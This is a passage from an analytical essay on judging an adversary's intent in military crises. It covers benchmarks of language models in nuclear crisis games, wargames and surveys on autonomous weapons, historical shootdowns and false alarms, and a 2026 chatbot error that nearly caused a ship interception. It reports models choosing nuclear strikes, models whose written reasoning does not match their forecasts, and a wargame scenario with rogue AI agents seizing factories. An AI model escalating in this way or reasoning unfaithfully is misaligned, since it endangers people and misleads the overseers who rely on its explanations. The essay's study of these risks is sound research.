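If a rival relies on a language model that anyone can rent or download, a government can run that model through the same simulated crisis a thousand times, which it could not do with the rival's admiral. League and Dawson argue that knowing which models an adversary uses, and for which kinds of problem, may help to predict its decisions.

A copy removes two obstacles described earlier, danger and the amount of data needed. A fast approach might start a fight with a real boat but is harmless in a simulation. Showing that a shot is very unlikely requires thousands of varied approaches, which could take years at sea but are a modest number of runs for a computer.

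Copies are useful only if models behave consistently enough for earlier runs to predict later ones. Some evidence suggests they do. In the crisis games, Payne found three distinct styles that persisted whichever side a model played. Claude was calculating, GPT-5.2 was restrained until a deadline approached, and Gemini was erratic. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found a similar pattern in game-theory experiments in 2025, with hopeful GPT models, a flexible Claude and a ruthless Gemini. The styles are more believable because they appeared in two different kinds of game, but an observer would need more than a label such as "erratic" to predict a particular move.

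*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, gave less encouraging results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. It varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times with the answers in a new order. On average, the models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

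A copy therefore often gives the observer probabilities instead of a single forecast. If it makes a nuclear threat in 20 of 100 runs, the observer can estimate the chance of a threat at 20 per cent, give or take about 8 points. This is valuable for planning, but the observer still does not know what the real system will do on the day, because the same model can make different random choices each time it runs.

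Probabilities from a copy also apply only to the conditions of the test. GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and each gives a different impression of it:

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Open-ended games | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Used them in every game |
| Touchent | Last move, no possible retaliation, told to win | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
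| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions with five possible answers | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

An analyst who saw only one of these rows could have concluded that GPT-5.2 was nearly pacifist, or that it almost always launches, depending on the row. The four rows do not contradict one another because they measure different things, but for the same reason it is not safe to infer one from another.

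Smaller changes to a scenario can also affect what models recommend. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8 percentage points, but had no significant effect on most of the other models.

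In Touchent's follow-up, telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, even though the original prompt was already in English. Few observers would think to check an adversary's prompt for such an instruction.

An observer therefore needs to copy the whole system: the model version, its instructions, language, tools, documents and time limits. Jensen and colleagues warn that a deployed model with its own setup may behave differently from the basic models they tested. League and Dawson add that developers may update a model during a study, and suggest keeping a fixed local copy. A fixed copy keeps the experiment consistent, but if the adversary installs the update, the observer will be studying a system the adversary no longer uses.

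An observer who doesn't know the setup can test many plausible ones. If a copy doesn't attack under any tested combination of language, deadline and instructions, the forecast is much stronger than if the observer tests only one. If the results vary widely, the observer at least learns which detail of the setup to investigate, much as a planner can use a set of possible payoffs to find which assumption a policy depends on.

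A copy also lets the observer read the reasoning a model writes before it decides, which an opponent would normally keep private. In Touchent's English runs where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral language in its reasoning and 11 of the 17 without it. Touchent chose the list of moral words after looking at the reasoning, so another sample might show a weaker link. The written reasons may also not be the real ones. In the deadline games, some models described a danger and then ignored it in their forecasts.

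The model's instructions are the most important part of the setup and may be the hardest for a rival to obtain. A navy that uses a publicly available model can keep those instructions as secret as its rules of engagement. If they tell the model to hold a disputed line whatever the consequences, a rival could test the public version thousands of times without ever including that instruction.

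## Wargames and surveys with human participants

Wargames with human players are few and small because a government can rarely get a dozen senior officials into one room for more than an afternoon, whereas it can run a copy of a rival's language model a thousand times. But they let researchers hear players argue about what an opponent's AI system is doing and how to respond. Surveys reach more people and make it easy to change one detail at a time, but respondents usually answer alone and face no consequences for their answers.

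### Autonomy as a signal

RAND ran a wargame with AI and autonomous weapons for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and they used these settings to signal resolve and commitment during the conflict. A player who hands a weapon over to its software is warning the other side that people might not step in to restrain it. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

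Those findings come from play. RAND separately lists other conclusions as implications for deterrence. One is that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The weapons described earlier, which advance when a commander slows down to show restraint, would be an example. But whoever runs a wargame decides what an imaginary machine detects, so play can't show how well a real one would interpret such signals. The result about speed also depends on assumptions about the machines. If those assumptions are right, the game shows that fast systems can cause unintended escalation, but a single game is little evidence of how often they would.

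Another weakness of autonomy settings as signals is that the other side may not see them. Radar can show ships moving up to the line, but not a change to a software setting. If the neighbour announced that its boats would now fire without human approval, the patrol boat's owner would have to decide whether to believe it.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, studied the most extreme version of this signal, a nuclear threat backed by an automatic launch system. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are normally hard to make convincing, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. They compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a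 computer does something similar, because the computer will carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automated nuclear threats are more effective than threats that leave the decision to humans. They registered their predictions in advance and ran experiments on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. All three experiments gave at least some evidence that automated threats were more credible or made people more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent", so a leader could not count on the effect.

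Researchers can tell respondents that a launch system is automated, but in a real crisis Russia would have to prove it. The Soviet system known as Dead Hand shows how hard that could be. Once activated, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and tested whether the link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an official in a bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Outsiders could easily have thought the system was more automatic than it was, and a government might encourage that mistake. Even if everyone believed the threat, it would reveal only when Russia might fire, not what it ultimately wanted in Estonia.

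### When players know little about the rival's AI

The 2023 CSIS exercise, which found that a rival's AI had no significant effect on strategy, also tested what happens when players do not know how the rival uses AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, whose small ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split them into two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other knew only that Purple had some. Purple followed a script and escalated regardless of what the players did.

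In the first round, the two groups applied about the same amount of pressure overall, but the group without the estimate chose mid-level responses 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the other group. CSIS interprets this preference for mid-level responses as probing. The group without the estimate also wanted more surveillance to find out how Purple was using AI, although some members feared that Purple would respond by deploying forces.

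The clearest difference came in the third round, after Purple had struck airfields, ports and early-warning radars. Players with the estimate chose limited strikes that left a way out, while those without it chose significantly stronger conventional attacks and argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". Not knowing how an opponent's AI worked seems to have led them to attack more forcefully.

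This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. Even if the estimate had made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 26 per cent of the time. The players also discussed each round in their groups, where one persuasive officer could have swayed the whole room, so the 29 players are not 29 independent observations.

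### A cyberattack with three suspects

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players had to decide what to do without even knowing whether their opponent was a state. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth session consisted entirely of people with government experience.

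The scenario opened with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The organisers did not say who was responsible. What participants wanted to do depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Preferred response | China's part in it |
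|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation against a rogue AI, so wrongly blaming China could turn a necessary partner into an enemy. Schelling's comparison of harms gives a rough idea of how sure the president should be before mobilising. If mobilising against an innocent China would be three times as harmful as seeking cooperation from a guilty one, mobilisation makes sense only when the probability of Chinese responsibility is above 75 per cent.

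Participants also looked for measures that would help no matter who was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These would buy time to investigate. But they said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, and an investigation would prolong that uncertainty.

In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their objectives. In all four sessions participants wanted to counterattack, though they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted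 to know whether the original attack had been deliberate and what motivated the agents, partly so that they could try to communicate with them.

The exercise did not test how well officials can identify an attacker, because the organisers withheld the answer in the first half and supplied it in the second. Every session discussed attribution, but the organisers had asked participants to consider it. The conflict between the possible responses is a more useful result, because it does not depend on anyone correctly guessing the attacker and a government could work through it before an attack.

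### Looking for Russia's plan

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. Participants had to judge whether the platform was civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment, and they had half an hour each turn to agree on a response.

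The AI's instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the greatest weight on Putin's regime. They also penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. Under these instructions, the AI kept up pressure while avoiding open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, circulated staged footage and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some attachés wanted to press on and others urged restraint.

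Participants recognised this mixture of legal argument, deniable action and military pressure as typically Russian, but complained that they could not interpret Russia's intent. Wolfe treats this as a shortcoming of the game and recommends instructing the AI to explain its decisions more fully. That would help anyone studying the game afterwards, but real opponents seldom explain their decisions.

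The AI may also have had little intent to infer. It had priorities and penalties but no defined goal for the crisis, and Wolfe notes that it acted consistently without clearly working towards an outcome. At one point it proposed a UN-hosted environmental conference on the Arctic, which seemed to serve no Russian purpose and may have been included only to fill out the diplomatic part of its plan.

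The attachés did better at working out the AI's policy. They noticed that it seemed to apply pressure whatever NATO did, and the instructions help to explain why. Events in the game could change the weights on Russian institutions, but typically by only 0.1, too little to change the AI's behaviour much. Someone who stopped looking for a grand plan and predicted continued pressure would probably have done well.

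The AI's mistakes were harder to interpret. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. Wolfe counts the AI's invented legal justification as a success, because it forced the allies to debate how to answer it, but also lists the SOLAS citation among the AI's factual errors. Both descriptions seem to fit. The other side can reasonably suspect a bluff when a diplomat miscites a treaty, but a language model may simply have got the treaty wrong.

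The AI never made a nuclear threat, unlike the models in Payne's games, and Russia specialists who reviewed its moves found it too measured. The penalty for escalation probably explains much of this, which fits League and Dawson's argument that a game's objectives drive escalation. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a different kind of opponent, an agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, which played against members of Congress. Such an agent may be closer to China's past behaviour, but it could also repeat that behaviour in a crisis where China would do something new.

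The NATO game had no comparison group in which people played Russia, so it cannot show whether an AI opponent is harder to read than a human one. The specialists judged whether the AI's behaviour was plausible, which does not establish that Russia would behave that way.

### Killed by a machine, or only a machine lost

People may react differently to an event because a machine was involved, even when they agree on what happened. For *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when an accident with a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops than when the accident involved only human operators.

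According to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, the main reason may be a desire to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". If so, the experts could accept that nobody had meant to kill the troops and still blame the government for leaving the decision to software. This is a problem for Leys's suggestion that governments could calm a crisis by agreeing to treat a shot as a malfunction, because a government that blamed its software might make the other side angrier.

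Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. If the neighbour's software judged the patrol boat hostile, its officers might hesitate more than if an analyst had reached the same conclusion. Hesitating would be useful if the alarm were false, but dangerous if an attack were coming. However, The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much. Both could be true, since an expert considering a written scenario has more reason to question the software than an operator who has watched it work correctly for months.

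Losing a machine has the opposite effect from being attacked by one. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to respond to a scenario in which a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

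All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four teams that had lost a drone did. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft was lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed version only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

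The size of the effect is much less certain. None of the four drone teams proposed a strike, but by the calculation used earlier for approaches without a shot, the chance that such a team would propose one could still be as high as 53 per cent. Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks in a game than they would in reality. This affects the comparison less, because it applies to both versions, but it is a reason not to assume that every real loss of a crew would lead to strikes.

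The discussions help explain the difference. All three teams that had lost a crew wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to attack again, and two wanted to punish it. No drone team expressed either wish. Concern about looking weak was about equally common in both versions, so it probably does not explain the strikes. The crew's deaths may, but the games did not include a version in which the crew survived.

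The drone teams acted with restraint. One moved future flights away from the border, while another sent a show of force towards it. A third planned to escort its drones with fighter jets, which would have exposed pilots to any further missile attack, and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Nobody played Katunia, so the games show each team's first response but not what would have followed.

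The result also fits an observation from RAND's 2020 wargame, that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. If shooting down a drone brings only a diplomatic protest, an opponent has less reason to hold back. The Forge argues that this makes both sides take more risks, and that they can misjudge the response. After Iran shot down a US drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike and then called it off.

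In the later book *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg concludes, much as Leys does, that drones make conflict more frequent but escalation less likely. Whether they make war less likely overall depends on the size of each effect. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each one would escalate, the total risk would rise by half. The seven games provide evidence about the chance that an incident escalates, but not about the number of incidents.

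An encounter between two uncrewed boats would combine the conditions of these experiments. If the patrol boat's software sank the neighbour's boat by mistake, nobody would die, which favours restraint. But the patrol boat's owner would have left the decision to a machine, which the experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey wanted to punish. In that survey the machine had killed people, and in the drone games Katunia had fired the missile deliberately, so neither result applies directly to the two boats.

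## The military record: judging intent under time pressure

Warship and air-defence crews have had to judge intent while operating real weapons, sometimes in about a minute, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their mistakes almost second by second. The observers in these cases were trying to interpret an airliner, allied jets, a NATO exercise, the American missile force and a cargo ship, all controlled by people. The record therefore shows people and machines misreading people, and it doesn't test inference about an opposing AI system.

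### Capability, opportunity and intent

An officer assessing a contact has to judge its capability, its intent and its opportunity, which is whether it could do harm from where it is now. If the neighbour knows that the patrol boat's gun has a range of one mile, radar can show whether the boat is close enough to do harm. No sensor measures intent, so officers infer it from behaviour. They can also mistakenly infer it from capability and opportunity, which makes any armed boat within range look hostile.

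Officers hardly need to judge intent once the other side has committed a hostile act, but by then they may have lost the ship. In May 1987 the crew of the US frigate *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet over the Gulf without treating it as a threat. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The US then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be attacked before firing, so more depended on how well they could recognise hostile intent.

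Published definitions give limited guidance. Under the US standing rules of 2005, whether an attack is imminent depends on all the facts known at the time. Commanders at any level can make that judgement, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. NATO's definition, as military lawyers usually quote it, requires both the capability to inflict damage and evidence of intent to do so. Neither definition specifies how strong the evidence must be. The firing-threshold calculation described earlier would determine this if anyone could supply the numbers it requires.

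Officers usually judge intent from indicators. For an aircraft approaching a ship, these include its speed, altitude and course, its radar emissions, its reply to electronic identification, and whether it follows a civil air route. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes how US Navy officers use these cues. They compare a contact with a mental template for a type of aircraft and adjust their threat rating according to how well it fits. This is fast, but an officer who starts with the wrong template will judge later cues against it.

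Intelligence agencies watch for slower signs of war, such as cancelled leave or aircraft moving to dispersed airfields. These have the same weakness as the patrol boat's alarm, because exercises produce them too. If forces cancel leave before nine in ten attacks and three in ten large exercises, and there are 20 large exercises for every attack, the chance of an attack when leave is cancelled is only about 13 per cent. A second sign that always accompanies the first doesn't change that estimate.

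### Estimating rules that nobody publishes

Officers also want to know when the other side will fire. They can start with its doctrine and laws, which show what it permits. For example, a 1982 Soviet border law allowed forces to use weapons against intruders they could not stop in other ways. Foreign pilots could learn from this that a Soviet commander might shoot, but not how long he would wait before doing so.

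Past encounters help in judging an opponent's intent until the opponent's rules change. Fischer (1997), a CIA historian, describes one such change in *A Cold War Conundrum*. In April 1983 US Navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, and Soviet forces did not fire on them. Moscow then reprimanded or removed several air-defence officers. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed 269 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization found in 1993 that Soviet commanders had assumed the airliner was an American reconnaissance plane. The reprimands may have made them quicker to shoot, but nobody has proved this. Anyone who relied on the April encounter to predict the Soviet response in September would have underestimated the danger.

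The third method is probing. Fischer describes how, from 1981, US bombers flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, while Soviet radars switched on and units went on alert. The flights showed how the defences reacted, as the feint did in the patrol-boat example. They were also meant to unsettle Soviet leaders, who were already looking for signs of a surprise attack.

### An airliner that looked like a fighter

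On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, about seven minutes after it took off. All 290 people on board died. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military jets.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, could compare the crew's memories with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system:

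| What crew members believed | What the recorded data showed |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sent an identification code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | It sent only a code of the kind airliners use |
| It was descending towards the ship | It was climbing |
| It was accelerating to about 450 knots | It was flying at about 380 knots |
| It was outside the civil air corridor | It was inside the corridor, a few miles from the centre line |

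The military code probably came from another source, possibly a military aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airfield as the airliner flew away. Somebody called out "F-14", and the ship already had intelligence warnings of a possible attack around the Fourth of July. Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation led crew members to unconsciously distort later readings, a process the report calls "scenario fulfillment".

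*The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) offers another explanation for the altitude error. The airliner's track number had changed during the encounter, and the system had reassigned the old number to a descending aircraft. A sailor who typed in the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. Aegis also made the error harder to notice because it showed altitude on a small display and did not show whether it was rising or falling.

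Several checks failed in the few minutes available. The cruiser sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. A sailor checked a timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. Someone in the control room suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers acknowledged this but did not get a conclusive answer.

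The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, also thought the aircraft might be an F-14 but judged it no threat. Iranian F-14s had little known ability to attack ships, and this one was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an attacker. In effect, he had considered capability before intent. He later said he had assumed the crew of the more advanced cruiser knew something he did not.

The crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. Iran's government then misread the crew's intent, if the American account is right, by calling the shooting deliberate. Some historians think that Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to enter their war with Iraq, and that this helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire later that month, an outcome nobody could have counted on.

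Rogers acted on bad reports even though good data was available. Fogarty observed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone. But the system had only tracked the aircraft and had not worked out what anyone on board intended, so Fogarty's observation does not show that the machine should have made the decision.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system classifies what it tracks by comparing features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent with stored criteria. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission. The software misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery appeared to be its target. The crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the classification and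 fired one missile, which killed both airmen.

The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, which made them broad enough to include a descending jet. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed without warning its pilots. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had no direct link to the wider air picture. They had followed the self-defence rules and their training, which taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

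The board also found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. A second look would have helped here too, but if the target had been a real missile, the crew might not have survived the delay.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer does not seem to have realised that the order would launch a missile.

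The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out how many chances there had been for a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to a low rate of about one in 20,000 sorties, but two is a large number compared with nine engagements of real missiles. Designers had built the system for heavy missile attacks, where most fast objects would be hostile, but nearly everything in the air over Iraq was friendly.

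Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* that the operators had too little expertise to supervise the software effectively. It usually needed no correction, so they had few opportunities to learn when it did. The Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes* all misidentified their targets, but the cruiser's crew overrode correct data with a false belief, while the Patriot crews in Iraq accepted a false classification from the software. Telling operators to trust the machine more would have helped on the *Vincennes* but made the problem in Iraq worse.

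### Looking for one intention

Soviet intelligence made an error in the early 1980s despite having months to examine the evidence. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced a worldwide operation to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the West. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to report on things such as lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, blood-donation drives and the movements of officials.

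Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many officers in the operation did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation. Nobody had a comparable duty to collect evidence that the West was not preparing to attack.

The KGB also had a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) described in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret review that the US government released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items into a score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet officials considered 60 adequate and anything below 40 dangerous, and by 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

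A score of this kind measures capability. It could warn of an attack only if Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead. The 40,000 items may all have been accurate, and better data would not have corrected that assumption, because the model did not measure American intent.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It included new message formats and periods of radio silence. Most indicators of an attack lose their value during such an exercise, because it is designed to reproduce the preparations for war.

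According to the advisory board, Soviet forces responded by putting nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level. This gave the Soviet side no further evidence of an attack and probably helped prevent escalation. But the board concluded that Perroots had acted on instinct. Nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might really be afraid.

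Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack. The advisory board thought the danger had been serious. US intelligence analysts had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack, and Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, reached a similar conclusion from Warsaw Pact archives. The top-level Soviet records that might settle the matter are still closed.

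If Soviet leaders did fear an attack, they knew who was acting and that the act was deliberate, but were wrong about its purpose. American analysts would then have made a similar error by dismissing real fear as propaganda. If Miles is right, RYAN is still an example of biased evidence collection, but Able Archer is a much weaker example of a near-war.

### Five missiles

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, about six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

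No official inquiry into this incident is public, so the details come mostly from interviews with Petrov and the recollections of a former commander, General Yuri Votintsev. Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had doubted the warning partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed a launch, but they could not have detected missiles so early in their flight.

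Petrov's first reason relied on a model of the opponent. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles, but half of all serious malfunctions would produce a small number of false launches. Seeing only five then reduces the odds of an attack by a factor of 50. Petrov expected the Americans to attack in a certain way and could see that the evidence did not fit, whereas RYAN had started from an assumption about American intentions and looked for evidence that fitted it.

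Petrov's reasoning would have failed if the United States had planned a small strike against Soviet leaders, which some Soviet officials feared. An opponent that knew the duty officer would dismiss five missiles could also send five. Petrov described the decision as roughly a fifty-fifty guess, and a correct guess does not prove that his method was reliable.

The computer reported an American missile launch that had not happened, much as the United States had reported a North Vietnamese attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never took place. Petrov's report stopped the error from going further, but he had no authority to launch missiles himself. His superiors would have had to pass on the warning and political leaders to act on it, so it is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war.

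### The Chinese ship in 2026

A more recent case involved a language model. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

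Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays the account of CNN's four sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

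Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Someone reading a raw chatbot answer would have had an obvious reason to check it. Putting the answer in the usual format added no evidence, but it could easily have led readers to assume that the answer had gone through the usual checks.

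The check worked because somebody went back to the original intelligence, and because ships move slowly enough to allow time for that. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery had a few minutes at most. Officials in 2026 evidently had time to prepare a boarding and review the source material, but they reviewed it only after aircraft had taken off. Reviewing it before the report circulated would have left more room for error.

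The United States knew whose ship it was and that the voyage was deliberate, so its error was mainly about the voyage's purpose. An armed boarding could then have led China to make its own error, mistaking the result of a bad report for a deliberate decision to confront China.

Much of the story remains unconfirmed. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unknown. According to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The accounts also differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, while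 Schuler and The Straits Times credit officials. The claim that the incident nearly started a war is one anonymous person's opinion, and a boarding might have ended without any shots being fired.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the news agency AFP. Feng's article, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes analysts but no government statement. One analyst, Shen Yi of Fudan University, called for ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and argued that the two countries could set these up without sharing algorithms or sensitive data.

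*Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general. They also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran, and asked whether there had been other failures that the public didn't know about. Their letter was based on press reports and did not independently confirm either incident. An inspector general with access to the chatbot's records could establish what the analyst asked, what the system answered and who approved the report.

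### Programmes that automate the judgement

Governments have been trying to automate parts of this work for decades. In 2018 DARPA announced COMPASS (Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios), which dealt with "grey-zone" activity, or hostile acts short of open war. The software was meant to combine AI with game theory to estimate an adversary's intentions and suggest actions that would reveal the most about them.

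COMPASS was therefore a programme for probing, with a similar aim to the algorithm that chose ranger patrols in the poaching game. Its probes could also look like attacks. DARPA does not appear to have published how often COMPASS correctly identified an adversary's intentions.

Earlier DARPA projects had more limited aims. From the mid-2000s, RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) used software to predict enemy moves in simulated city battles against human players. ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, forecast events such as rebellions and international crises. In *Crisis Early Warning and Decision Support*, O'Brien (2010), who managed ICEWS, reported accuracy above 80 per cent. That figure means little unless we know how common crises were. If 5 per cent of the periods tested contained a crisis, a program that never predicted one would be right 95 per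 cent of the time.

Even a good forecast of a crisis would not identify its cause. A program could learn that troop movements often come before fighting without learning whether the troops moved because they planned to attack or because they feared an attack.

Recent programmes have put AI into more of the process. Schuler describes a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and includes a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information. Adversaries can also automate intelligence collection. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user of its Claude models who was building software to track US naval forces from public data. Such software can help analysts judge opportunity by showing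 where a ship is, but it cannot establish the captain's orders.

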